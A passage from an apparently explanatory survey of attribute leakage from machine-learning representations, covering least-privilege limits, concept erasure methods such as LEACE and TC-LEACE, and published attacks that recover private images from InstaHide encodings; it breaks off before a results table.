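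Comparing attacks with imputation has since become common. *DeSIA* (2025), a paper on attacks against published statistics, calls the problem the "imputation issue" and notes that recent work tests attacks with and without the model. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) applies the same check to synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones).

### Separating the sources of a correct guess

In most of the earlier experiments, the attacker has a representation and no other facts about the person. Stadler and colleagues point out that some of what such an attacker learns is unavoidable, because anyone who receives the task label can infer whatever is associated with it. This is fundamental leakage, which amounts to imputation by someone whose only known fact is the task label. Conditional leakage is what the representation reveals beyond that. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, the two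 are

fundamental leakage = log₂ (accuracy of the best guess from the label ÷ accuracy of the majority-class guess)

conditional leakage = log₂ (accuracy of the best guess from the representation and the label ÷ accuracy of the best guess from the label)

Suppose half of a group of patients smoke. Someone who knows each patient's diagnosis can correctly guess whether the patient smokes in 70% of cases, and someone who also has the representation can do so in 84%. Fundamental leakage is log₂(70 ÷ 50), or 0.49 bits, and conditional leakage is log₂(84 ÷ 70), or 0.26 bits. A hospital that wants to share diagnoses can only try to reduce the conditional leakage.

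These definitions make some of Song and Shmatikov's results easier to interpret. Their FaceScrub gender classifier leaked 4.57 bits about identity. Gender alone can explain at most one bit of that, so at least 3.57 bits were conditional leakage. Almost all of the 0.55 bits that the UTKFace classifier leaked about race were also conditional, because race and gender are nearly independent in that dataset. In their chest X-ray audit, He and colleagues also isolate conditional leakage, by comparing patients with the same diagnosis.

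Fundamental leakage can still be harmful. Stadler and colleagues measured it in LFWA+, a set of 13,143 face photographs with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as "smiling" and "attractive". The labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31, so an attacker who sees only the "attractive" label has a small advantage in guessing the "male" label. People who let an app rate their attractiveness may not realise that the rating also reveals something about their gender.

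### The least-privilege theorem

In computer security, the principle of least privilege requires that each program and user have only the access needed for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975. Several machine learning papers proposed applying it to representations, so that a server would receive what it needs for its task and nothing else. Stadler and colleagues gave this idea a precise definition. A representation *z* satisfies the principle with parameter γ if, for every possible attribute *s*,

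accuracy of the best guess from *z* and *y* ÷ accuracy of the best guess from *y* ≤ 2^γ

The definition does not allow any attribute to have a conditional leakage above γ. Without the comparison with the label, the definition would rule out the task itself, because an attribute almost identical to the task label would count as a leak whenever the model predicted the label well.

They measure usefulness on the same scale:

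utility = log₂ (task accuracy ÷ accuracy of always guessing the most common label)

They prove that if the label is never completely certain, a representation that satisfies the principle with parameter γ cannot have utility above γ. For example, a model that raises task accuracy from 50% to 90% has a utility of log₂(1.8), or about 0.85 bits. For some attributes, its representation must then make an attacker at least about 1.8 times as accurate as the label alone would. The result holds for any training method and network. It also applies to local differential privacy, which adds noise to each person's data before anyone else receives it.

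The proof uses a measure called maximal leakage, from Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. It is the leakage about whichever attribute leaks most, and it has a simple formula:

maximal leakage = log₂ Σ_z max_x Pr[*z* | *x*]

For each possible representation *z*, the formula takes the highest probability that any input *x* produces it, then adds up these probabilities and takes the logarithm. If the encoder adds no noise, the result is the logarithm of the number of different representations it can produce.

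The proof then takes two steps. First, if every label is possible for every input, knowing the label never rules out an input, and Stadler and colleagues show that maximal leakage is then the same whether or not the attacker knows the label. Second, the label is one of the many things someone might try to predict from *z*, so the utility of predicting it cannot exceed maximal leakage.

The theorem gives a minimum for leakage, and ordinary encoders can leak far more. A noiseless encoder that gives each of 1,024 photographs a different representation has a maximal leakage of 10 bits, even if its utility for the task is only 0.85.

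### Which attribute has to leak?

The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but that attribute may be one that nobody wants to protect. Suppose there are only two photographs, A and B, and they are equally common. People label A as smiling 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The encoder transmits only which photograph it received, and the classifier answers "smiling" for A and "not smiling" for B. The classifier is right 90% of the time, so its utility is 0.85 bits, as before.

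An attacker who knows the label and tries to identify the photograph it belongs to is right 90% of the time without the representation and 100% of the time with it. The representation therefore improves the attacker's accuracy by a factor of 1.11, well below 1.8.

To find an attribute that leaks more, take the cases that people labelled as smiling. Give each A a random number from 1 to 9, and each B the number 10. Nine tenths of these cases are A, so all ten numbers are equally common, and an attacker who knows only the label guesses the number correctly 10% of the time. An attacker who also has the representation is right one time in nine for A and every time for B:

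0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2

The same trick works for the other label if A and B are swapped. The representation makes the attacker twice as accurate, so the theorem holds, but the attribute is a meaningless serial number. The representation also contains no more information than the model's prediction. By this definition, even a server that receives only the prediction gets more than the least privilege.

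The factor of two remains even if the labels are almost certain, so a large ratio does not have to mean a large risk. Suppose people give A or B the unexpected label only once in a million cases. With more serial numbers, the representation would still double the attacker's success, but only from one in a million to two in a million.

If people never gave an unexpected label, the theorem would no longer apply. The label would then be a deterministic function of the photograph, so the encoder could compute it and send only that, revealing nothing else. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge this exception but argue that uncertainty is realistic for labels such as "smiling", because people disagree about them and make mistakes. It is less realistic for tasks with a definite answer, such as checking whether a number plate is on a list.

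They also note that a definition restricted to attributes that someone could feasibly identify might allow a better trade-off. Such a definition would probably exclude random serial numbers, but extending the existing proof to it would require new mathematics.

### A limit for one chosen attribute

A developer usually wants to hide a particular attribute, such as race. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, proved a limit for this case, for a task label and a sensitive attribute that each have two values. They define the attacker's advantage as

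advantage = max |Pr[attack answers "yes" | group 1] − Pr[attack answers "yes" | group 0]|

where the maximum is over all possible attacks. It is 0 if the representation hides the group completely and 1 if it gives the group away. Their limit on the task classifier's error rates in the two groups is

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ ½ (*d* − √advantage)²

Here *d* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much the distribution of the task label differs between the groups. The limit applies when the advantage is at most *d*².

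Suppose the task is to predict who has a high income, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other do. Then *d* is 0.53, so if the representation hides the group completely, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 14 percentage points.

A more direct argument gives a stricter limit. If the classifier can't tell the groups apart, it must predict high income equally often in both. If it does so for half the people in each group, it is wrong about at least 30% of each, and any other rate also makes the two errors add up to at least 60 points. In general,

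error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |difference between the groups' label rates| − advantage

For labels with two values, this limit is always at least as strict as the one from Zhao and colleagues.

Both limits disappear when the label is equally common in the two groups. Gender and race in UTKFace come close to this, so neither limit explains why a gender classifier must reveal race. A representation that contained only the predicted gender would reveal almost nothing about race, unless the classifier's mistakes were concentrated in some races. This is the main weakness in the argument that overlearning is intrinsic. The theorem that requires a leak does not specify which attribute leaks, and the limit for a chosen attribute allows the developer to hide race with almost no loss of accuracy.

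The limits do not determine whether a developer can achieve this with a representation that is still rich enough to share. Zhao and colleagues compared nine methods on the Adult data, with income as the task, and on UTKFace, with gender as the task. None achieved both perfect accuracy and perfect hiding. Adversarial censoring generally offered the best trade-off, while adding noise for differential privacy either reduced accuracy a lot or hid little.

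They also report a guaranteed minimum error for any attacker, but it is not as firm as it sounds. If *H* is the uncertainty about the attribute, in bits, that remains after seeing *z*, then

attacker's error ≥ *H* ÷ (2 log₂(6 ÷ *H*))

The researchers could not compute *H*, so they used the loss of their best trained attack instead. No attack can have a loss below *H*, and most have a higher one, so the reported guarantee may be too high. Elazar and Goldberg's results show how much worse a training adversary can do than a fresh attacker. The formula itself can also make the guarantee too low. When *H* is one bit, the attacker can only guess at random and is wrong half the time, but the formula guarantees an error of only 19%.

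### Hiding one attribute and finding another

Stadler and colleagues used LFWA+ to test whether ordinary attributes leak as much as the theorem's worst case requires. They chose 12 attributes, including smiling, pale skin, heavy makeup, gender and being white. For each attribute, they trained a network to predict it, then attacked the network's last layer to infer each of the others. The attacker held a fifth of the photographs as auxiliary data. One attack used only the task label, and another used both the label and the representation. They measured conditional leakage as the difference in success between the two attacks.

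For every task, at least one other attribute had a conditional leakage greater than the model's utility. The model that predicted smiling revealed whether the person was white, and the one that predicted an oval face revealed a lot about gender. Meaningless attributes alone could have satisfied the theorem, so these results are separate evidence that real attributes leak.

On some tasks, however, leakage can exceed utility without being large. If 80% of faces share a label, even a perfect model has a utility of only log₂(1 ÷ 0.8), or 0.32 bits, because always guessing that label is already 80% accurate. A modest leak of an attribute that divides the faces more evenly can exceed that.

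The researchers then censored each model's most exposed attribute with gradient reversal and ran the attacks again. Censoring reduced the leakage of the chosen attribute, but in every case the leakage of some other attribute exceeded the model's utility. Stadler and colleagues call this a "whack-a-mole" effect, in which suppressing one attribute increases the leakage of another. The censoring penalty applies only to the chosen attribute, so the encoder can still encode information about the others.

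They got similar results from other layers of the network and from ResNet-18. They also tested collaborative learning, in which people keep their data and send only the changes it would make to the model. These updates leaked attributes as well. On the Adult data, with income as the task, they used a censoring method that maximises the adversary's uncertainty. Conditional leakage exceeded utility for two of the four attributes tested (age, education, race and sex).

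In the face experiments, each model had only one censored attribute, and the attacker could choose a target from the other ten afterwards. This is a realistic threat to someone who shares a representation without knowing who will use it or why. The experiments do not show that censoring every attribute on a list would fail. Stadler and colleagues accept that censoring can sometimes limit the leakage of a single attribute. That may be enough for a hospital with one known attribute to hide.

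## Can the attribute be erased from a finished model's representations?

Censoring requires retraining the encoder, which isn't always practical. A hospital may use a public image model that it can't afford to retrain, and a company that retrains its face recognition network must enrol every customer again. Concept erasure avoids retraining by transforming the finished model's representations.

The usual transformation treats each representation as a point in a space, with one dimension for each number in the representation. The line between the average point for patients with a chest tube and the average point for patients without one gives a direction. The data holder projects out this direction by moving every point along it until all points have the same position in that direction, which makes the two averages coincide.

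### A warning from word embeddings

Researchers tried projection early on with word embeddings, which represent each word by a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found the direction that separates pairs such as "he" and "she" and removed it from the embedding of every word that is not gendered by definition. Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

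Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that words' gender associations were still easy to recover after the projection. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest associations before the projection, half masculine and half feminine, and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. Using the projected embeddings, it predicted the associations of the other 4,000 words with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% for the original embeddings. They also clustered the 1,000 words with the strongest associations, without using gender labels. The two clusters matched gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the projection.

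The projection had changed each word's position relative to "he" and "she" but hardly affected its distance from other words. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which act as proxies for gender much as the remaining columns of a table do. The test covered only words with strong gender associations, so the accuracy would presumably be lower for the rest of the vocabulary.

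Part of the problem was the choice of direction. Removing the difference between "he" and "she" does not make the average vectors for masculine and feminine words equal, and the success of the clustering suggests that those averages were still well apart.

### Linear guardedness and LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformation stops linear attacks on an attribute exactly when it gives every group the same average representation. The transformed representation then *linearly guards* the attribute, meaning that for every convex loss, including the standard logistic loss, no linear predictor (a weighted sum plus a constant) has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction.

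One half of the proof shows that if all the groups share the same average point, a linear predictor can't do better than a constant prediction. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average point. With a convex loss, the average loss over the group is at least the loss at that average output (Jensen's inequality). Giving everyone the output at the shared average point therefore does at least as well as the predictor.

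Many transformations make the averages equal, including one that replaces every representation with zeros. Among all transformations that multiply *z* by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE makes the smallest change, measured by mean squared distance:

*z*′ = *z* − *W*⁻¹*PW*(*z* − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, and *W* rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. *P* keeps only the part of the rescaled point that lies along the direction between the groups. The formula then undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result from *z*. If the attribute has two values, *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations, this becomes

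*z*′ = *z* − *t d*, where *t* = *d*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*z* − μ) ÷ (*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹*d*)

The average of *t* is exactly 1 higher in one group than in the other, so subtracting *t* times *d* cancels the difference between them.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from the language model BERT's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy in predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

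They claimed protection only against linear predictors. They conjectured that it is infeasible to stop every nonlinear attack without damaging the representation, unless the data holder knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the attribute could be encrypted inside the representation, and the eraser would have to break the encryption to find it.

A much simpler pattern can defeat LEACE. Suppose one number in the representation is 1 or −1, equally often, for patients with a chest tube, and 0 for everyone else. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but an attacker who squares the number can identify every patient with a tube.

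### What a neural network finds after LEACE

He and colleagues tested LEACE on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels. They used four general-purpose encoders and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each pair, one attribute was the task label and the other stood in for a sensitive attribute. They used photographs of three separate groups of people to fit LEACE, train the attack and test the attack.

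On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear attack had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every pair and encoder, as LEACE mathematically guarantees. On new faces, linear attacks averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder. This small leak arises because LEACE estimates the group averages from a sample, and small errors add up over 768 dimensions. A small neural network averaged 0.863 to 0.903 on the same representations. Among faces with the same task label, LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original leakage, measured as AUROC minus 0.5.

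*TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found an equally sharp contrast in face recognition. Before erasure, a linear attack predicted gender with 65.1% balanced accuracy and a neural network with 95.8%. After LEACE, the linear attack fell to 48.0% but the neural network reached 96.0%, so an audit that used only the linear attack would have missed the leak.

### Two audits that missed a leak

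The chest X-ray test is closer to a real data release. He and colleagues used 19,237 images from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, and RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on other chest X-rays. As in the hospital example, the task was to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment.

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the two are strongly associated. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore impute tube status fairly well by ranking patients with a collapsed lung above the others. The AUROC of this ranking is the *imputation ceiling*, the most anyone can achieve from the diagnosis alone:

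ceiling = ½ + ½ |Pr[collapsed lung | tube] − Pr[collapsed lung | no tube]| = ½ + ½ (0.881 − 0.109) = 0.886

After LEACE, the representations passed two common audits. In the first, a linear attack on the data used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of 0.5. In the second, the stronger of a linear attack and a neural network, both trained and tested on other patients, reached 0.804. This is below the ceiling, so the representations seemed to reveal less about tubes than the diagnosis did.

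The researchers then gave the attacker each patient's diagnosis and compared only patients with the same one. The attacker could still identify who had a tube, with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. LEACE had removed only about a quarter of the conditional leakage.

An attack that beats the ceiling proves that the representation reveals something beyond the diagnosis, but a score below the ceiling is inconclusive. In this dataset, about 80% of the pairs that the overall AUROC compares have different diagnoses. LEACE made these pairs harder to rank, which lowered the overall score even though tube status could still be predicted from the representation among patients with the same diagnosis.

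The erasure also made the representations less useful. The AUROC of a linear model that detects a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while that of a neural network doing the same task fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. LEACE had left most of the information about the diagnosis in the representations but made it hard for linear models to use.

### Why the two goals conflict

A hospital might want tube status to be unreadable both across all patients and among patients with the same diagnosis. As He and colleagues prove, no representation can linearly guard tube status in both senses if tubes and diagnosis are associated and a linear model can still detect the diagnosis.

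Suppose a linear model gives patients with a collapsed lung an average score of 1 and other patients an average of 0, and within each diagnosis the average is the same with or without a tube. But 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of patients without a tube, so the average scores of these two groups are 0.88 and 0.11. Linear guardedness across all patients requires the two averages to be equal.

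One way to remove it is to lower the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77:

| Patients | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 1 | 0.23 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 1 | 1 |
| No collapsed lung, tube | 0 | −0.77 |
| No collapsed lung, no tube | 0 | 0 |

Both groups now average 0.11, so the score passes the overall test. But patients with a tube now score 0.77 lower than others with the same diagnosis, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can infer tube status from the score. The score also barely separates treated patients with a collapsed lung (0.23) from healthy patients without a tube (0). The only way to avoid both problems is to make the score useless for detecting a collapsed lung.

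Real erasers don't simply shift scores, but the losses in the X-ray test followed this pattern. Comparisons between patients who differed in both diagnosis and tube status accounted for 73% of the linear model's loss in AUROC. He and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts this part of the loss before erasure. Its average error on CelebA was about 0.003. On the X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128.

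For the biographies, Belrose and colleagues measured how much the profession classifier's success rate differed between men and women in the same profession. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased representations.

The same conflict applies to nonlinear erasers. Suppose an eraser makes the representation independent of tube status, so that an attacker who has only the representation can only guess. A proof by He and colleagues shows that if this representation still carries any information about a diagnosis associated with tube status, it must reveal something about tube status to an attacker who knows the diagnosis.

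A representation that reveals nothing about the attribute on its own can still reveal it to someone who knows the task label, even when the label and the attribute are unrelated. Suppose the label *y* and the attribute *s* are independent coin flips, and the representation is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. The representation is 1 half the time whatever *s* is, so it reveals nothing about *s* by itself. But an attacker who also knows *y* can work out *s* with certainty. If *y* and the representation are both 1, for example, *s* must be 0.

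This matters more if the attacker has the task label. A hospital that shares representations for training usually shares the diagnoses too, so the attacker in the X-ray test is realistic. An attacker who intercepts a new patient's representation may not know the diagnosis and would first have to estimate it from the representation.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

If the recipients are allowed to know the diagnosis, the hospital gains little by hiding what the diagnosis already reveals. He and colleagues therefore let the overall averages differ between patients with and without a tube. Their eraser, TC-LEACE (TC stands for task-conditional), makes the two groups' average representations equal only within each diagnosis.

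The formula is the same as for LEACE, except that *P* now keeps up to two directions. One is the difference between collapsed-lung patients with and without a tube, and the other is the same difference among everyone else. To fit the eraser, the hospital needs a set of patients labeled for both diagnosis and tube status. It can then apply the same transformation to any new image without either label.

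The table gives AUROC for the original representations and the two erasers.

| What the model or attack predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same comparison, linear attack only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
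| Collapsed lung, linear model, patients without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

TC-LEACE restored about three quarters of the usefulness that the linear model had lost under LEACE, with almost the same conditional leakage. Some of the recovered accuracy might come from the model using chest tubes as a shortcut for the diagnosis, which doctors would not want. But the linear model also did better with TC-LEACE than with LEACE on patients who had no tube, where this shortcut can't help. An audit that measured only the attack on all patients would wrongly rate TC-LEACE as leakier than LEACE, because it would count what the diagnosis alone reveals about the attribute.

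TC-LEACE improves usefulness more than privacy. A conditional leakage of 0.767 is still a serious leak, and its guarantee covers only linear attacks on the data used to fit the eraser. Patients with a tube but no collapsed lung are rare, so one of the eraser's two directions was estimated from only about 100 of them.

A hospital releasing a fixed set of images can reduce this last problem by fitting the eraser on the representations it will release. In that setting, linear attacks within each diagnosis fell to 0.502 and 0.483 with TC-LEACE, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 with LEACE. A neural network still reached 0.655 with TC-LEACE, compared with 0.740 with LEACE.

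The X-ray evidence also comes from only one pair of labels in one dataset. On CelebA, TC-LEACE clearly helped only when the task and the attribute were strongly associated, and its overall gain in usefulness was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### An eraser that increased the leak

He and colleagues also tested orthogonalisation, a defence that other researchers had proposed for chest X-ray representations. It uses regression to estimate how the attribute shifts the representation, then subtracts that shift. To apply it, the hospital needs to know the attribute of every patient whose representation it releases.

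Among patients with the same diagnosis, the neural network's AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944. With two other encoders, it rose from 0.814 to 0.880 and from 0.803 to 0.946.

For each patient with a tube, the method subtracts the full difference between the average patient with a tube and the average patient without one. Much of that difference comes from the collapsed lungs that patients with tubes usually have. A patient who has a tube but no collapsed lung is therefore corrected for a condition they don't have, and so stands out from other patients without a collapsed lung. LEACE has the same problem, but this method leaves a particularly clear mark because it moves every patient with a tube by the same amount.

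### Nonlinear erasers

Other researchers have tried to remove nonlinear traces as well. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained a series of small networks, each of which transforms the output of the last. The training objective penalises the output's dependence on the attribute, using a measure that can detect nonlinear patterns and is zero only when the output and the attribute are independent. It also rewards dependence on the original representation and, if available, on the task label.

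In tests on biographies and tweets, attackers could still predict the sensitive attribute after the best earlier erasure methods, with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common class. Obliviator reduced the accuracy of even the strongest of several nonlinear attacks to near that baseline.

How much erasure reduced task accuracy depended on both the model and the data. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only mildly when the representations came from the language model DeepSeek and profession labels were available during erasure. In a set of tweets, erasure reduced accuracy more when Akbari and colleagues strengthened the association between race and sentiment, so that up to 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and up to 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English.

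The near-chance gender result mentioned at the start comes from the eraser in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Like the information penalty in censoring, this eraser uses a decoder that receives the attribute label, so the erased representation does not have to store gender. A second penalty discourages any remaining dependence on gender. On BERT representations of biographies, the method kept profession accuracy at about 74%. At a similar gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 61% with profession labels and 56% without them.

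The paper also proves that a method that achieved both perfect rebuilding and perfect independence would remove the attribute and nothing else. But the theorem assumes the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping, and gender is not independent of profession. In simulations, a small dependence did only slight damage.

These results are good evidence that an eraser can hide gender from an attacker who has only the representation. They don't show that gender is hidden from someone who also knows the person's profession, because the main tests measure gender accuracy over all professions together. The conflict that He and colleagues proved may not fully apply here, because their proof covers tasks with two labels and the biographies have 28 professions. For example, a representation could distinguish two professions with the same share of women without revealing anyone's gender.

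### When the task is to recognise the person

Erasing an attribute such as gender is harder in face recognition, where a system stores a representation of each enrolled person, called a template, and compares it with new photographs. Öztürk and colleagues point out that a template that identifies someone exactly also determines that person's recorded gender, so it can't be independent of gender. Removing gender must therefore reduce recognition accuracy.

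The argument shows that erasing gender must make face matching less accurate, but not that the loss is large. If each of 1,000 women shared a template with a different one of 1,000 men, the templates would be independent of gender, yet only about one in 2,000 pairs of different people would match by mistake. No real encoder could arrange this for faces it has never seen, so the loss in practice has to be measured by experiment.

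TEMPER replaces each template with a shorter one computed by a linear formula. The formula starts from principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which faces vary most. Training then adjusts it to make a classifier's gender predictions as uncertain as possible. An extra term keeps two templates of the same person about as similar as they were before.

The main measure of usefulness is the true match rate, the share of same-person comparisons that the system accepts. The researchers set the system to wrongly accept only one in 1,000 comparisons between different people. Without removing gender information, they measured a true match rate of 97.6%. With gender leakage limited to 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, TEMPER achieved a rate of 82.4%, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. With leakage of up to 55%, TEMPER's rate rose to 92.1%.

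Shortening the templates accounts for part of the protection. Principal component analysis alone, with no gender labels, reduced gender leakage from 96.0% to 58.4% when it kept 22 of the 512 dimensions, and the true match rate was 82.3%. When it reduced leakage to near chance, the true match rate was only 5.1%, so TEMPER's use of gender labels matters most when the operator wants the strongest protection.

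TEMPER's results for ethnicity are less certain. With four groups, guessing is right 25% of the time, and TEMPER reached a true match rate of 79.6% with leakage of at most 27.5%. But when the researchers trained attackers on half of the test dataset and attacked the people in the other half, every ethnicity setting they tried leaked more than 27.5%. The two best settings leaked 28.7% and 30.0%, and leakage in another rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. For gender, leakage in one of the near-chance settings rose to 53.6%, and in another it stayed below 52.5%.

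## Does scrambling the training examples protect what is in them?

Instance encoding is meant to hide the whole record, whereas censoring and erasure each hide a chosen attribute. For example, a hospital could transform its images, upload only the results, and let someone else train an ordinary model on them. If the transformation hides the originals, any model trained on its output hides them too. The hospital would avoid the lost accuracy of differential privacy and the slow computation of cryptography, which are the usual methods of private training.

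Carlini and colleagues asked whether any encoding of the images can be both useful and private. It is trivial to achieve only one of these, either by leaving every image unchanged to keep it useful or by replacing every image with a blank to make it private.

### How InstaHide works

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed a scheme that won second place in that year's Bell Labs Prize. In its strongest version, it blends two private images, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with four public ones, *p*₁ to *p*₄, from a large collection such as ImageNet:

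encoding = σ ∘ (λ₁*x*₁ + λ₂*x*₂ + λ₃*p*₁ + λ₄*p*₂ + λ₅*p*₃ + λ₆*p*₄)

The weights λ are random and add up to 1. Pixel values can be positive or negative, and σ is a random list of plus and minus signs that flips the sign of about half of them. The scheme also blends the two private labels, so an encoding might have the label "0.3 cat, 0.2 dog". It draws new partners, weights and signs in every round of training, so each private image appears in many encodings.

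The table shows test accuracy in percent on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs). The differential privacy figures come from earlier work.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5 | 94.8 | 77.9 |
| Differential privacy | 98.1 | 72.0 | – |
| InstaHide, blending 4 images | 97.8 | 90.7 | 73.2 |
| InstaHide, blending 6 images | 97.3 | 89.8 | 71.9 |

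InstaHide also added less than 5% to training time. Huang and colleagues knew that blending alone was not secure, because an attacker can detect which blends share an image and average them. They argued that the sign flips prevent this, because an attacker would have to guess either all the signs or the public images in the blend. Guessing two public images out of ten million means searching about 10¹⁴ combinations.

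They also conjectured that an attacker could not tell which encodings came from the same private image. As evidence, they showed that encodings of different images had nearly identical summary statistics and pixel distributions. They did not claim that their method was as strong as standard encryption, and they released a challenge dataset to encourage attacks.

### What no useful encoding can hide

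Carlini and colleagues proved limits on how well any encoding can prevent an attacker from telling two possibilities apart. In their first result, the attacker knows the encoded dataset is one of two that differ in a single example. The two versions of that example have the same label, so the attacker can't use the labels to tell the datasets apart.

The proof starts with two datasets labelled by opposite rules, so that "yes" in one means "no" in the other. Anyone can tell their encodings apart by training a model on the encoded data and checking which rule it learned. The proof then turns the first dataset into the second by replacing one example at a time, in three stages of *n* replacements each, where *n* is the size of the dataset. The replacements are chosen so that no single one changes the labelling rule. Since the encodings of the first and last datasets are easy to tell apart, at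 least one of the 3*n* replacements must be detectable to some extent.

The guaranteed advantage over guessing is small, at most a third of a percentage point for 100 examples. The result also applies to training with differential privacy. It rules out the near-perfect secrecy of cryptography, but it does not show that instance encoding is worse than other methods.

In the second result, the attacker has a much larger advantage. The result covers schemes such as InstaHide that encode images separately from their labels, and it assumes the encodings are good enough for learning many unrelated tasks. The attacker has one encoding and two candidate images, and tries to determine which image was encoded.

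Suppose the attacker trains models on encoded data to answer 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions about an image, and each model is right 70% of the time. On average, their answers for an encoded image will match the true answers for the original on 70 questions and the true answers for an unrelated image on 50. The attacker can usually identify the original by combining the answers, even though each one is weak evidence.

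A data holder could try to avoid this by designing the encoding for a single task. In the extreme case, they would encode each image as just its correct label, which is perfectly useful for that task and reveals nothing else. A third result shows that this is nearly the only way to avoid the problem. Either an attacker can tell encodings of the same class apart, or someone can extract an almost perfect classifier from the scheme. If nobody can build such a classifier for a task, an attacker can tell these encodings apart.

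These results do not show that an attacker can recover an image, because someone choosing between two candidate images already has both. Carlini and colleagues state that their proofs do not rule out an encoding that prevents reconstruction. They had to attack InstaHide directly to show that it fails even to prevent reconstruction.

### Recovering the images

Their attack has three stages. The first takes the absolute value of every pixel, which discards the signs. This loses no information about the original images, because the encoding had already flipped the signs at random. Huang and colleagues had noted that flipping signs at random is equivalent to keeping only absolute values, but they had expected the loss of the signs to be enough protection.

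The second stage groups the encodings that share a private image. The researchers made their own encodings from public images and trained a neural network to detect whether two encodings share a source image. It classified 91% of pairs correctly in a separate test, which contradicts the conjecture that matching is hard.

A single comparison at that accuracy is too unreliable. The challenge contains 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, so only about 4% of pairs share a private image. If the network errs equally often on pairs that share an image and pairs that don't, its false matches outnumber its true ones by more than two to one. The attack therefore builds each group one encoding at a time, adding the one that best matches all current members. A second network then compares every encoding with four members of each group, which raises accuracy to 96%. Finally, an algorithm assigns each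 encoding to exactly two groups, because InstaHide always blends two private images.

The third stage solves for the originals. The blended labels reveal the weights, except when both private images belong to the same class, in which case the attack assumes equal weights. For each pixel position, every encoding then gives an equation of the form

|λ₁*a* + λ₂*b* + noise| = observed value

where *a* and *b* are the unknown pixels of the two private images, and the public images count as noise. Each private image appears in about 100 encodings. The attack searches for the pixel values that leave the least noise unexplained, and a small network then corrects the colours.

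The attack took under an hour on the challenge and produced recognisable versions of all 100 private images. The InstaHide team had not published the originals for comparison, but Carlini and colleagues obtained them through a separate attack on the random number generator in InstaHide's code. The reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals.

Blending more images made the attack work better, because a sum of many public images behaves more like the random noise that the attack assumes. In a later version of their paper, Huang and colleagues noted that their security analysis might need revision.

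*InstaHide's Sample Complexity When Mixing Two Private Images* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020), by a largely different team, suggests that the challenge was not unusually favorable to attackers. It proves that if the images were random noise, a number of encodings proportional to *n* log *n* would be enough to determine all *n* private images exactly. For 100 images, *n* log *n* is about 460. The algorithm in the proof tries every combination of signs, which takes exponential time, so the result shows that the encodings contain the information but not that an attacker can extract it quickly. The practical attack exploited the structure of real images, which random noise lacks.

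### Data augmentation and a second attack

The first attack works only if a given pixel of a private image is in the same place in every encoding. Many developers shift, crop or rotate training images to improve accuracy, a practice called data augmentation, and InstaHide's published code included this option. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, found that augmentation defeated the first attack because the matching network became less accurate and the equations combined pixels from different parts of the image.

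They then built a second attack, whose matching network gives more weight to the centre of each picture, where augmentation changes less. In one test, this network was right for 92% of pairs, compared with 71% for the original design. Another neural network roughly aligns all the encodings in a group, merges them and removes the noise.

The table gives the average structural similarity between the recovered and original images, a score that is 1 for identical images. It includes a version of the first attack that uses the new matching network.

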